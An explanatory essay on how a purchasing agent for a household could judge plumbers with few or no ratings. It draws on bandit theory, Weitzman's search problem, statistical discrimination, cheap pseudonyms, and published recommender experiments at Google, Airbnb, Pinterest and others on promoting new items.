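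Discounting has much the same effect as shortening the horizon. Suppose the household values next year's money 3% less than this year's, and there is a 7% chance each year that it moves away or B retires. With three years between repairs, each repair counts for about 73% as much as the one before. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, uses 1 / (1 − discount factor) as the natural horizon of such a problem. With a discount factor of 0.73, the horizon is fewer than four repairs. Researchers often use a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 repairs.

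Many systems use a simpler rule, the upper confidence bound, because it needs no prior and little computation. It scores each option as if it were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a version called UCB1, in which the buyer first tries every option once. After that, an option's score is its average result plus the square root of 2 log(T) / n, where T is the total number of choices and n is the number of times the buyer has tried that option. A high score can come from good results or from a lack of data, and either is a reason to try the option if the buyer has plenty of time to use what it learns.

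This rule gives bad advice for a single household. It would send C first only because nobody has rated them. Between A and B, even with T set at only ten, A scores 1.04 and B scores 2.07, though the highest possible success rate is 1. B would have to botch seven repairs in a row before the rule chose A over B.

Russo proves that the Gittins index and an upper confidence bound are nearly the same for very patient buyers when results follow a bell curve. He also warns that upper-bound rules can explore wastefully when results are noisy and the buyer has few purchases ahead, which describes household repairs fairly well. A developer who copies such a rule from a news or advertising system, which may have millions of choices still to make, would in effect be testing sellers at users' expense.

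### Risk aversion and the cost of a bad job

Even a cautious household needs to compare only the chance that the repair goes badly, if it is buying a single repair that goes either well or badly. That chance is 7.4% with A and 12.5% with B. The 12.5% already reflects B's short record, so an agent that marks him down further for "uncertainty" counts the short record twice.

Risk aversion should enter the calculation through how much the household minds the loss. For a family without savings, a 1,000-dollar repair bill may hurt as much as 2,000 dollars would hurt someone else, and B would then need a discount of 102 dollars. *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xu and Haskell, 2018) replaces the average with measures of risk such as conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst cases. If the household cared only about the worst tenth of outcomes, its average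 loss there would be 738 dollars with A and the full 1,000 with B. The discount B needs would rise from 51 to 262 dollars with no change in either plumber.

Some people also dislike not knowing the odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. Anderson (2012) shows that it lowers people's Gittins indexes below the optimal level, so they seem to undervalue what they could learn by trying something. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, extend the index to such buyers and illustrate how their aversion to uncertainty interacts with their willingness to explore. B's short record raises his score under an optimistic rule and lowers it under a cautious one. An agent working for the household should use the household's own attitude to uncertainty if it knows it, and shouldn't build in a dislike of newcomers that the household may not share.

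The kind of purchase matters more than any of these refinements. With the beliefs in the table, the discount B needs is always about 5% of the cost of a bad result. If the household is buying a phone cable and a bad one would cause 10 dollars' worth of nuisance, a seller with B's record needs to be only 51 cents cheaper. The buyer finds out within a minute whether the cable works and can return it. Someone who often buys such things can try unfamiliar sellers at very little cost.

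Gas and electrical work is at the other extreme, because a bad job can burn the house down. If a bad job caused 100,000 dollars of damage, B would need a discount of more than 5,000 dollars, which is more than most repairs cost. Customers can tell whether the boiler heats the water but not whether a joint will leak gas next winter, so A's 372 good ratings are weaker evidence of safety than of skill with dripping taps. A licence or an inspection certificate is better evidence of safety, and the agent should refuse anyone without the required licence, however good their ratings. A trial would also teach the household little, because it may never find out how safe the work was.

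### What a phone call can settle

Hiring B is an expensive way to find out about him, and the agent can often learn something useful by asking first. Economists have a precise theory of when asking is worth the trouble. In 1979, Martin Weitzman described the problem as a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a cost of opening. The searcher opens as many as they like and keeps one prize.

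Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, retell Weitzman's example of two boxes. One costs 15 to open and is equally likely to hold 55 or 100. The other costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of holding 240, but otherwise holds nothing. The first box has a higher average value and a lower cost, yet the searcher should open the second one first. If it is empty, the searcher loses only the 20 paid to open it and can still open the first box, while finding 240 ends the search.

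Weitzman's rule gives every box a reservation value. If the searcher already holds a prize of that value, the expected improvement from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. The two boxes have reservation values of 70 and 140. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once the best prize found is higher than the reservation value of every unopened box.

In the leak example, the opening fee is the delay caused by a phone call to B. Suppose hiring A is worth 200 dollars to the household, so that B at the same price is worth 149. The agent doesn't know B's quote, but there is a one-in-four chance that it will be 100 dollars lower than A's, and otherwise it will be the same. On average B still looks 26 dollars worse than A, so an agent that compares only averages won't call. But a low quote would make B worth 249, a gain of 49 dollars, and a high one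 would leave the household free to hire A. The call is therefore worth about 12 dollars. If the delay does only 2 dollars' worth of harm, the agent should call. In an emergency the delay may do far more than 12 dollars' worth, and the agent should send A without calling B.

The agent should also usually ask for the price first, and for references only if the price makes the choice close. If the quotes are equal, learning B's true rate is worth less than 6 dollars, as before. If B turns out to be 51 dollars cheaper, the two sellers are equally attractive, and the same knowledge is worth about 26 dollars. Scully and Terenin extend the theory to inspections in two stages, each with its own cost. The searcher can use the same kind of index after the first stage to decide whether to go on to the second.

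The agent can't learn B's true rate from references, because B will choose customers who liked him. If it counts ten happy references as five ratings, B's expected rate rises to 89.7%, and the discount he needs falls from $51 to $30. If the agent instead picked ten customers at random from B's invoices, it could count each one as a full rating.

The agent can learn more, at less expense, by checking a licence. Suppose C's homemade page mentions a licence and C quotes 100 dollars less than A. Suppose also that one such claim in five is false, and that plumbers who make false claims do only 70% of jobs well. Without checking, the agent should estimate that C is 6 dollars worse than A and choose A. But it can check the public register in a minute. If the licence is real, C is 24 dollars better than A, and if it isn't, the household hires A and loses only the minute. On average, the check is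 worth 19 dollars to the household. Farronato and colleagues also found some evidence that human buyers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, which makes sense if a licence is most informative when buyers have little other information.

Buyers can also hire someone unchecked. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) studies this much harder version of the problem, in which the searcher may take a box unopened. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, finding the exact best plan is computationally intractable in general, but that plan has at most one box that it would ever take unopened. A searcher who decides in advance which boxes to inspect before taking them can still get at least 80% of the best achievable value. Plumber A is the natural one to hire unchecked, since one more phone call adds little to 400 ratings. Checking the others before hiring them is a sensible simplification.

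An agent with a duty of care to the household may therefore owe it these calls and checks whenever they are expected to save more than they cost. Sellers with little online data benefit most, because theirs are the answers that can change the agent's estimate. However, the calculation leaves out the time these sellers spend answering.

### Getting the prior right

The prior is the weakest part of this approach. It barely affects A's estimate, which draws on 400 ratings, but it counts five times as much as B's own record, and C's estimate depends on it entirely. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* says a main drawback of such methods is that the algorithm may lack full information about the true prior.

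A modestly higher site average can reverse the ranking. Suppose the typical plumber on the site gets 95% good ratings, not 85%, and the agent again counts this as 20 jobs. A's expected rate is then 93.1%, B's is 95.8% and C's is 95%. A now ranks last because his long record shows that he is slightly below average. At that weight, B overtakes A once the typical rate exceeds about 91.5%. Online ratings are often generous, so an agent should check the site's average before treating 93% as a sign of quality.

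The discount B needs also depends on the weight of the prior. Giving the 85% average the weight of twenty jobs assumes that plumbers are fairly alike. If they vary more, and the average should count for only five jobs, B's four good ratings matter more and the discount he needs drops from 51 dollars to 12. A flat prior puts C's chance of doing a good job at 50%, which is too low for a licensed plumber, though it may seem the fairest choice because it assumes nothing.

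Suppose the agent sets the typical rate at 75% when it is really 85%. It will then require B to be 130 dollars cheaper before recommending him, although 51 dollars would be enough. Whenever B's discount falls between those figures, the household overpays for A by up to 79 dollars. Even an agent that serves only its user therefore has a reason to correct the error.

The error also tends to go unnoticed, because an agent that seldom hires newcomers gets little evidence that its prior is too low. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* proves, for its bell-curve model, that the Gittins strategy eventually recovers from even a very poor prior, but warns that results over a limited time may be significantly worse. A household with only a handful of repairs ahead of it will not hire often enough to benefit from that recovery.

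The developer is better placed to fix the prior, since it can see many hires. It could check how the next jobs went for plumbers who once had four ratings. That sample is imperfect because newcomers who got work may have been better connected or cheaper than those who didn't, and those who gave up leave no later record. The developer can also compare predictions with results. If newcomers whom the agent recommends for their low prices keep doing better than it predicted, the prior is too low. The estimate has to cover bad newcomers as well, including any who have registered a new name to escape an old reputation, so it could turn out lower than the average for established plumbers. A lower estimate would be a fair reason to rank C lower, provided it came from the records of actual newcomers and not from missing data.

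## Who pays and who gains when many buyers learn from each other

When one household hires B and leaves a rating, every household in town can read it, so the town as a whole has more reason to try B than any one household does. But the household that hires B bears the whole risk of a bad repair and gets only a small share of the benefit. Economists call such information a public good, something everyone can use regardless of who produced it, and people acting separately tend to produce too little of it.

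### How sound choices keep B at four ratings

As long as A and B quote the same price, every household's agent has good reason to hire A. B therefore stays at four ratings, even though he has a 24% chance of being the better plumber.

Whether a market escapes this pattern depends on whether its jobs reveal good workers or bad ones. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) models an employer with one task to assign and two workers, *a* and *b*, of whom *a* is slightly more likely to be good. In jobs such as selling or entertainment, good workers occasionally have a conspicuous success. If *a* goes for a while without one, the employer's opinion of him falls to the level of her opinion of *b*, and she treats them equally from then on. In jobs such as routine surgery or flying, bad workers occasionally fail conspicuously and good ones don't. Each month without a failure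 therefore raises the employer's opinion of *a*, and *b* gets a turn only if *a* fails. If *a* has an 80% chance of being good, *b* has an 80% chance of never working, even if his own chance of being good is 79%.

Plumbing seems closer to surgery than to show business, since a good repair is one after which nothing goes wrong. Price cuts may also help B less than one would expect, because A can match them. When Bardhi and colleagues let wages vary, the disfavoured group still waited longer for work and earned less, because a limited number of tasks went first to the workers who offered the most value. However, this effect is strongest where work is scarce, and most firms in Jobber's survey had plenty of work.

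The same thing can happen to a whole class of sellers. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models companies that hire one after another and share everything they learn. None is prejudiced, but they must learn separately for each social group how well credentials predict skill. If the first few hires from a small group happen to go badly, companies underestimate that group, stop hiring from it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

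When each vacancy has one candidate from each group, companies correct this error because the majority candidate is sometimes weak and they hire the minority candidate instead. When there are many majority candidates, at least one is nearly always decent, so the error can persist. In a simple version of the model with 1,000 hires, a ratio of about ten majority candidates to one minority candidate is enough to create a substantial risk that companies never hire from the minority again.

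Plumbers without reviews are a group in this sense. An agent has to judge C by a licence, a homemade page and a phone call, and it can learn how well those signs predict good work only by hiring plumbers like C. If the first two it hires each flood a kitchen, and it can choose from a dozen well-reviewed plumbers instead, it may never try a third.

### What a shared trial costs

Suppose the town agrees to give B 17 jobs, the number he would have to do well in a row to overtake A. At equal prices, each job costs the customer an expected 51 dollars, so the 17 jobs cost about 870 dollars. Knowing B's exact rate would be worth only half a percentage point, or 5.56 dollars, on each later job. If 17 jobs revealed that rate, the town would need nearly 160 later jobs to get its money back.

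But 17 jobs are too few to show it. Only a perfect run would put B ahead, and then by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the trial is worth about 11 cents on each later job. A longer trial that can end early does much better. Suppose the town gives B up to 50 jobs but goes back to A as soon as B has botched three. This trial lasts 27 jobs on average, and B comes out ahead in about 18% of cases.

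| Trial of B at A's price | Expected cost to early customers | Expected gain per later job | Later jobs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 jobs, if they revealed B's exact rate | $870 | $5.56 | about 160 |
| 17 jobs, with what they actually reveal | $870 | $0.11 | about 7,600 |
| Up to 50 jobs, ending at the third bad one | $725 | $2.69 | about 270 |

A better stopping rule would lower the 270 somewhat, but under any rule the gain is limited by how many jobs B can do. If he can do 200 jobs a year for these households, the longer trial takes well over a year to pay for itself and then brings in about 540 dollars a year.

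B may also keep the gain. If he does all 50 jobs well, his expected rate reaches 95.9%, which makes him worth 33 dollars a job more than A. He can then raise his price by nearly that much, leaving later households hardly better off than if they had never heard of him. The early customers would in effect have paid to get B established, which is a reason for him to charge them a low price.

Trials of unreviewed sellers are more worthwhile when the town learns from them about a type of seller rather than one business. If trials show that agents underestimate unreviewed plumbers in general, every household can use that correction when considering any such plumber, so its value isn't limited by the number of jobs one plumber can take.

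Komiyama and Noda's main remedy is a subsidy of this sort, in which the government pays a company the difference between an optimistic estimate of a candidate's skill and the best estimate. The payment is large for unfamiliar groups and shrinks as data come in, but the total still grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. In an improved version, the subsidy stops once there are enough data for ordinary variety among candidates to sustain learning without it, and the total hardly grows.

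Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. An interview can reveal something that the data missed, but the rule can also keep a skilled majority candidate from becoming a finalist. Their verdict is therefore mixed, and they think the rule works better as a temporary measure. The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be to reserve one shortlist place for a plumber with few ratings until the agent has learned to judge such plumbers.

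### Steering buyers without paying them

Some economists have asked whether a platform could get buyers to explore just by choosing what to tell them. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models buyers who arrive one at a time and choose between two options. Each option has an unknown value that is the same for every buyer. In the paper's example, the first option's value is anywhere from −1 to 5 and the second's is anywhere from −5 to 5, with all values equally likely, so the averages are 2 and 0.

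The first buyer takes the first option. If everyone can see the result, the second buyer tries the other option only when that result is below zero, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries the other option, even though its result might have been 5.

A platform can do better if it alone sees the first buyer's result. It recommends the second option to the second buyer whenever the first option was worth less than 1, without disclosing that value. The buyer knows this rule, so he can work out that the first option was worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second option also averages 0, so he has no reason to refuse. The second option therefore gets a trial one time in three. Later buyers are easier to persuade, because the platform may be recommending the second option after someone has tested it and found it better. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of buyers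 who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many buyers follow.

Given what he knows, the second buyer expects to lose nothing. But if the first option yielded 0.8, the platform knows that it is sending him to something worth 0 on average. A household's agent has to judge by what it knows, because V is the agent's best estimate. For such an agent, this would be a subsidised trial that depends on withholding information a loyal agent would disclose.

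Steering wouldn't work for B in any case. Kremer and colleagues point out that it is impossible if the familiar option can't turn out worse than the average for the unfamiliar one. Given A's 400 ratings, the chance that his true rate is below 87.5% is well under one in a thousand, and the household can read those ratings itself. Steering is more likely to work in a town where nobody has a long record.

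Two of their other results are more useful here. If buyers don't know whether they come early or late, the conflict disappears, because each of them wants the rule that is best for the average buyer. A household choosing an agent for the next twenty years is in roughly that position and might agree in advance to occasional trials. The other result is that a planner with money to compensate buyers should spend all of it on the second one, who is the first who could be asked to explore. In the town's case, that means compensating B's earliest customers.

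Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study how often a platform can recommend untested products, which they call "spam", before people stop following its recommendations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 new films are good and that a film is worth watching only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The platform's own research has confirmed ten good films, which it recommends to everyone. Of the 90 unconfirmed films, 30 are good. If the platform recommends each of these 90 to a third of its users, a typical user gets 40 recommendations, ten confirmed and 30 unconfirmed. Of those 40 films, 20 are good, which is just enough to keep users watching. If the platform recommended every film to everyone, the share of good films would fall to 40% and users would ignore its recommendations.

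In the full model, a platform should recommend a new product sparingly at first, because users know the platform can't have learned much yet. It can recommend the product more often as time passes and good news becomes more plausible, but it should stop once the continued lack of news makes the product look poor. The platform's own research replaces some of the trials and makes its recommendations more believable. Without it, users who doubt the product at the start will never try it. For plumbers, the equivalent is checking a licence or inspecting a finished job.

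Users' scepticism therefore protects them. Che and Hörner also consider users who follow every recommendation. If there are enough of these users, the best policy starts by spamming everybody with recommendations. Sceptics ignore the spam, so the trusting users bear the risk of finding out whether the product is good. A household that lets its agent book a plumber without checking the choice is like a trusting user. In a 2018 interview for the Toulouse School of Economics, *Do you trust recommendations?*, Hörner said that some users will get terrible recommendations for the benefit of others and that firms should try to subsidise those users.

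*Incentive-Aware Recommender Systems in Two-Sided Markets* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to many sellers and returning customers. A customer follows a recommendation only if the expected reward is at least *c*, the value of doing something else. The platform starts with one seller it knows to be better than *c*. It then recommends either the best seller found so far or an untested one. It tells customers how often it recommends each and what rewards earlier customers got, but not which sellers those rewards came from.

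When past rewards average *M*, and *M* is below *c*, the platform can recommend the untested seller at a rate of λ / (2(*c* − *M*) + λ), where λ is a safety margin of at most three quarters of the known seller's lead over *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.80 and past rewards average 0.75. If the known seller's average is 0.90, the platform can send up to 43% of customers to the newcomer. If it is only 0.84, the share falls to 23%. The cold-start problem is worst where customers have good alternatives or the best of the platform's known sellers is mediocre. Exploration can't begin unless some seller is known to be better than *c*. Newcomers in this model depend on the trust that established sellers have earned for the platform, so B can benefit from A's presence.

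Dai and colleagues also limit the share of disappointing recommendations any one customer can receive. The platform may try out a seller on a customer only if that customer's share would stay within the limit even if the seller disappointed. At a limit of 10%, a customer needs nine satisfactory visits before the first trial. A household with a leak every three years would reach that point after 27 years, so in practice the trials would fall on landlords and other frequent buyers, who also have the most use for what they learn.

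This approach is hard to apply to plumbing because it requires that customers not know which seller earned which rewards, and a household can look up the name on a plumber's van.

### When ordinary differences between households are enough

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) treats exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another. An algorithm would pass over what looks best now only for the sake of future users, so they impose this side effect on the current user.

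One group of users can also make another worse off. In an example based on driving directions, a standard optimistic algorithm that serves only a minority of drivers soon stops making serious mistakes. When the majority joins, the minority's total loss keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of drivers. In a slight variation, the majority's presence helps the minority just as much, and Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always give the minority the better of the two outcomes. Trials may therefore benefit a town on average while harming a group within it.

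Their more hopeful result concerns the "greedy" algorithm, which always picks what looks best for the current user. It can get stuck, as the town does with A. But if the users and options vary enough from one choice to the next, it does nearly as well as any other algorithm could, and the harm to the minority almost vanishes. Because different options look best to different people, the algorithm gathers data without anyone making a sacrifice.

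In the plumber's case, a household will choose B for its own benefit if he is worth 51 dollars more to it than A, apart from the quality of the work. He might be free tonight when A is not, or live nearby and charge nothing for travel. If that is true for one household in ten, 170 households will give him 17 jobs, and each customer will have made the best choice for itself. The same number of jobs cost 870 dollars when the town arranged them as trials.

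Buyers get this free information only if the agent asks B about his price and whether he is available that evening, so a filter that drops everyone with fewer than 20 reviews cuts it off. Variety won't always be enough, either. If the town has a dozen plumbers as good as A, one of them will probably be available tonight, and B may still not get the job. This is Komiyama and Noda's problem of the crowded majority. Raghavan and colleagues also assume that what an algorithm learns from one option carries over to the rest. That assumption is suitable for learning how much a licence is worth, but buyers can learn about B's own workmanship only from B's jobs.

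### Why distrust of newcomers can be useful

The case for helping newcomers has so far rested on the assumption that they are new, not existing sellers using new names. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, consider markets where anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking another name. If buyers treat every new name well, a cheat can swindle a customer, change names and start again. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to "pay their dues", which means accepting worse treatment until they have built up a reputation. Because changing names would mean going through this again, people have a reason to protect the reputation they have.

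Honest newcomers also pay these dues, which is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation than paying dues does in a large market where people meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change names and occasionally make mistakes.

The strongest objection to subsidised trials is that a swindler can benefit from them again each time he takes a new name. An agent that sends customers to newcomers at full price spares those sellers the cost of earning buyers' trust, whether or not they are honest.

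Neutral evaluation holds up better against the objection because it already requires newcomers to charge less until they build a record. On the beliefs used so far, a plumber with no ratings must charge 76 dollars less than A on his first job, and the gap narrows with each success. If every job goes well, he catches up after 21 jobs, having given up about 640 dollars in all. An established plumber therefore has good reason not to abandon his name for a 300-dollar deposit.

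A seller who doesn't intend to build a reputation loses only the 76-dollar first-job discount each time he starts under a new name. If such sellers are common, an honest estimate of a newcomer's reliability has to account for them. Suppose one new name in ten belongs to a swindler who botches every job. C's expected success rate drops from 85% to 76.5%, and the discount he needs to offer rises from 76 dollars to 161. The swindler's presence costs each of the nine honest newcomers another 85 dollars on their first job, even though the agent has not treated any of them unfairly.

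### Licences, fees and guarantees

The remedy is to make names harder to replace or to deter cheating in some other way. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's work, covers payments for identifiers and identifier commitments, which tie a person to a single name.

A plumber's licence comes close to a commitment of this kind. C can change the name of his business in an afternoon, but the licence is harder to change because it belongs to the person who passed the examination. If agents can look up complaints by licence number, C can no longer escape old complaints by changing names, and the extra 85 dollars of suspicion goes away. The agent will know that C isn't a worse plumber using a new name, but it still won't know how good he is. The check also fails where plumbers need no licence, where a firm works under one employee's licence, or where the register doesn't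 list complaints.

An entry fee works without a register. A fee of 300 dollars for each new name makes a 300-dollar swindle pointless, but a retired plumber who does ten jobs a year pays 30 dollars a job in his first year, while a busy one with 500 jobs pays 60 cents. Such a fee would drive away small sellers with little online data. A bond is easier on honest newcomers, because they get the money back after, say, 20 jobs without an upheld complaint. They still have to find the cash, though, and somebody has to decide which complaints to uphold.

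A guarantee goes further because it covers poor quality as well as fraud. If B promises to pay 410 dollars whenever a job goes wrong, his offer is worth as much to the household as A's at the same price. If he does 87.5% of jobs well, as expected, the promise costs him an average of 51 dollars a job, the same as the discount he would otherwise have to give. But B may know more about his work than his four ratings show. If he really does 95% of jobs well, the guarantee costs him about 20 dollars a job, and if he does only 80% well, it costs 82. A newcomer who knows his work is better than expected should therefore prefer the guarantee, while one who knows it is worse should prefer the discount, so the agent can treat a guarantee as some evidence of good work.

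But a promise is worth very little from someone who can change his name tomorrow, so an insurer or a platform would have to hold the money and settle disputes about whether the tap was dripping before B touched it. Where such a scheme exists, B can pay to get started himself, for less than it would have cost the early customers, and the household's agent can recommend him at no loss to the household.

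## What recommender platforms found when they promoted new items

Large websites help new items get started by showing them more often than their records would justify. These sites use recommender systems, software that predicts what each user will like, mostly from what earlier users watched, clicked or bought. A new video or holiday home has no such history, so it is in the same position as C. Several companies have tested remedies on millions of users and published the results.

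### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

Platforms normally test a change with an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a control group. When the change is to promote new videos, the test measures the downside, because the treated users see more unfamiliar videos and some of those are dull. But both groups share the benefit, because when treated users discover a good new video, their reactions enter the shared data and the platform starts recommending it to the control group too. The test can then show a loss even if everyone ends up better off. A developer that had half the town's agents try B would face the same problem, because the other half would read his new ratings.

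Most tests are small, which makes this worse. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each new video gets so few extra views that the catalogue hardly changes.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Google dealt with both problems by splitting the videos as well as the users on one of the largest short-video platforms. Each group might contain 5% of the users and 5% of the videos, and users get recommendations only from their own group's videos. The team often kept all of a creator's videos in one group so that one video's success couldn't help another video in a different group. Because each group has the same share of the platform's users as of its videos, a new video gets about as much attention as it would if the whole platform adopted the change.

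The control group used the normal system, which had no deliberate exploration. In the treatment group, the platform reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had passed a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and competed like any other. Su and colleagues then counted the videos that went on to earn more than a given number of positive reactions without help. They excluded reactions during the promotion, since a video can collect those just by being shown more often.

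| Positive reactions earned after the promotion | Period | Change in the number of such videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The promotion therefore produced both more hits and more minor successes. The seven-day gap between the groups widened over time, because creators in the treatment group made more videos that gained an audience.

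A separate four-week experiment tested whether viewers care about the size of the catalogue. For each treated user, the platform hid a random share of all videos but still ranked as many candidates as before. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and fell further as the weeks passed. The loss was roughly proportional to the reduction in the usable catalogue. Su and colleagues infer that a larger catalogue would make users more satisfied, though they expect the gain to level off eventually.

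That inference is the weakest part of the argument, because hiding videos people already like is not simply the reverse of adding ones they have never seen. Su and colleagues also don't give the size of the short-term loss, saying only that ordinary tests of exploration often measure neutral or negative engagement. The experiments with reserved slots therefore prove a large gain for new videos, but not that viewers gained more than they lost.

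Two of the team's other tests measured viewers directly. One used a version of Thompson sampling, a gentler form of exploration than reserved slots. The number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks, and the usable catalogue grew by 5% to 6% in a separate split of users and videos. In the other test, the team trained one model on data from users who received exploratory recommendations and another on data from users who didn't, then ran both without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users better, and its lead kept growing for three months. Trials can therefore improve a system's estimates for items in general, as well as for the items it tried.

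Such effects can take a long time to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes a YouTube experiment in which the benefit of more varied recommendations was still growing after four months. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares ways of promoting new music on YouTube Music's home page, notes that its two-week tests can't show whether later effects would offset or amplify the gains.

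### How Airbnb moved from a boost to an estimate

An older case is the most useful for a purchasing agent because it involves bookings that cost money. Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* that guests had to work harder to find the new homes they eventually booked. The team's measure of ranking quality, which is higher when the booked home appears nearer the top, was 6% lower for new listings than for established ones. Differences as small as 0.7% had previously changed bookings.

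The team first gave new listings a boost that placed them higher than the ranking model would have. It tuned the boost until total bookings were the same as without one. At that level, new listings got 8.5% more impressions on the first page of results.

The team found this boost for newcomers hard to justify. It could accurately measure how much the boost worsened search results in the short term, but not what the extra listings were worth in the long term, so the people involved argued about how large the boost should be without reaching an answer that satisfied everyone. Fixing a total budget for exploration didn't settle the matter either. Trying new listings is valuable where demand is high and good homes are scarce, but it gains little where many good homes stand empty. Those conditions also vary with the season and the size of the party, so the team would have needed thousands of local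 settings.

A new listing has a known price, location and set of amenities, and lacks only bookings, clicks and reviews from guests. The existing system filled these gaps with constants that staff had chosen. Haldar and colleagues then replaced the constants with averages for nearby listings with the same guest capacity, calculated over a moving period to allow for the season.

To check the estimates, the team took established listings from past searches, treated them as new by replacing their real history with estimates, and measured how far their rank moved. Each rank R received a score of log 2 / log(2 + R), and the error was the squared difference between the real and estimated scores. A listing that ranked 2nd scores 0.5. If the estimates put it 14th, it scores 0.25 and the error is 0.0625. The same 12-place drop from 62nd produces almost no error, because few guests look that far down.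 The new estimates cut this error by 42%.

Established listings are the ones that survived, so an estimator that is too generous to newcomers could still do well in this check. In the live test, which is better evidence, bookings of new listings and their share of first-page impressions each rose by 14%, and total bookings rose by 0.38%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a home that one group books is no longer available to the other on those dates, but the direction is encouraging for both guests and new hosts.

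### Subsidising newcomers and estimating them accurately

A boost ranks new listings higher because they are new. An estimator can rank a new flat higher if similar flats on its street fill up quickly, and lower if they don't. Improving the estimate is neutral evaluation, but ranking a newcomer above its best estimate gives it a subsidised trial.

Airbnb's boost was probably only partly a subsidy. If the ranking had already been accurate, moving new listings up should have reduced bookings. The team detected no reduction from the tuned boost, perhaps because it partly offset ranking errors that the estimator later corrected more precisely.

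The same thing can happen with plumbers. The agent that set the typical rate at 75% instead of 85% asked B for a discount 79 dollars too large. A bonus of that size for every plumber with a short record would correct the mistake for B, but it would be about 16 dollars too small for C, who has no ratings, and about 34 dollars too large for someone with 20 good ratings and no bad ones. Correcting the typical rate to 85% fixes all three cases without a bonus.

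Online shops have used similar methods. *Aggregated Customer Engagement Model* (2021) describes a two-week test of a search ranking that relied less on past customer behaviour. Products launched in the previous three days got 12.4% more impressions and 17.54% more purchases, which is about 4.6% more purchases per impression. The ranking was evidently finding better new products, or better matches for them, as well as showing more of them. In *Behavioral Feature Boosting via Substitute Relationships for E-commerce Search*, Dong, Momma and colleagues at Amazon (2026) give a new product a provisional history taken from the clicks, purchases and ratings of its substitutes. They report better search results and more discovery of new products, and the system has served customers since 2025.

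Airbnb has since made its ranking less dependent on guest behaviour. *BiListing* (Guy, Tan and colleagues, 2025) represents a home by its photos, which are available from the first day a home is listed. In a test, this method produced a statistically significant rise in guests who booked and didn't cancel. The paper leaves a closer study of new listings to later work, so it's unclear how much of the gain went to them. Airbnb's *How search results work* still tells hosts that the algorithm aims to make new listings "show up well", but doesn't explain whether that involves a boost.

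Sellers can also supply information. *Advertising as Information for Ranking E-Commerce Search Listings* reports a large experiment at JD.com that used sellers' willingness to advertise as a clue to the quality of new products. Both JD.com, a Chinese online shop, and its customers benefited. A plumber's guarantee could provide a similar clue without favouring whoever has the largest advertising budget.

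### Finding the stage where newcomers disappear

The largest recent result comes from Pinterest, where people save and share images, including pictures of products. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) considered splitting both users and items, as Google had done, but rejected the idea for three reasons. Dividing several catalogues consistently across three parts of the site would cost too much. Users who see only a small share of the catalogue don't behave as they would with all of it, so the test can't measure their experience accurately. The smaller catalogue also makes the site worse for those users, which limits how many tests the company can run at once.

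Pinterest instead withholds all new content from one group of users over a long period. Everyone else gets the new content, but Pinterest removes an equal amount at random from their catalogue so that catalogue size can't explain the difference. In 2025, new content produced 18.5% more shopping sessions. The gain in successful sessions of all kinds was 24% larger in North America than the year before, and 49% larger elsewhere. The number of content providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year.

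This comparison measures the combined value of having new content and promoting it. A shop that stopped adding stock would lose customers even if it had never run a trial. The growth between 2024 and 2025 is better evidence about the new system, though other things at Pinterest may also have changed. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that the long-term gain in user retention outweighs the short-term loss from exploration.

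They also traced where new items got lost. In recommendations of related images, new items reached the final ranking about as often as old ones and then dropped out. In search, they dropped out before the final ranking, although a wider search showed that relevant new items existed. This is especially relevant to plumbers, because favouring new sellers in the final ranking can't help one that the search never returned. *Serving the Long Tail* (2026) found a similar gap at a vacation-rental marketplace. A system based on guests' behaviour returned an empty list for about 3.2% of 1.6 million properties, or roughly 51,000 homes. A language model that worked from property descriptions filled all of those lists.

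Pinterest also found that replacing missing data with a naive default value could significantly penalise new items. Reading C's empty field as a zero is the same mistake. Pinterest instead filled the gaps with random values typical of the whole catalogue. In training, it also randomly hid parts of items' past engagement from the ranking model, so that the model learned to rely more on the items' content.

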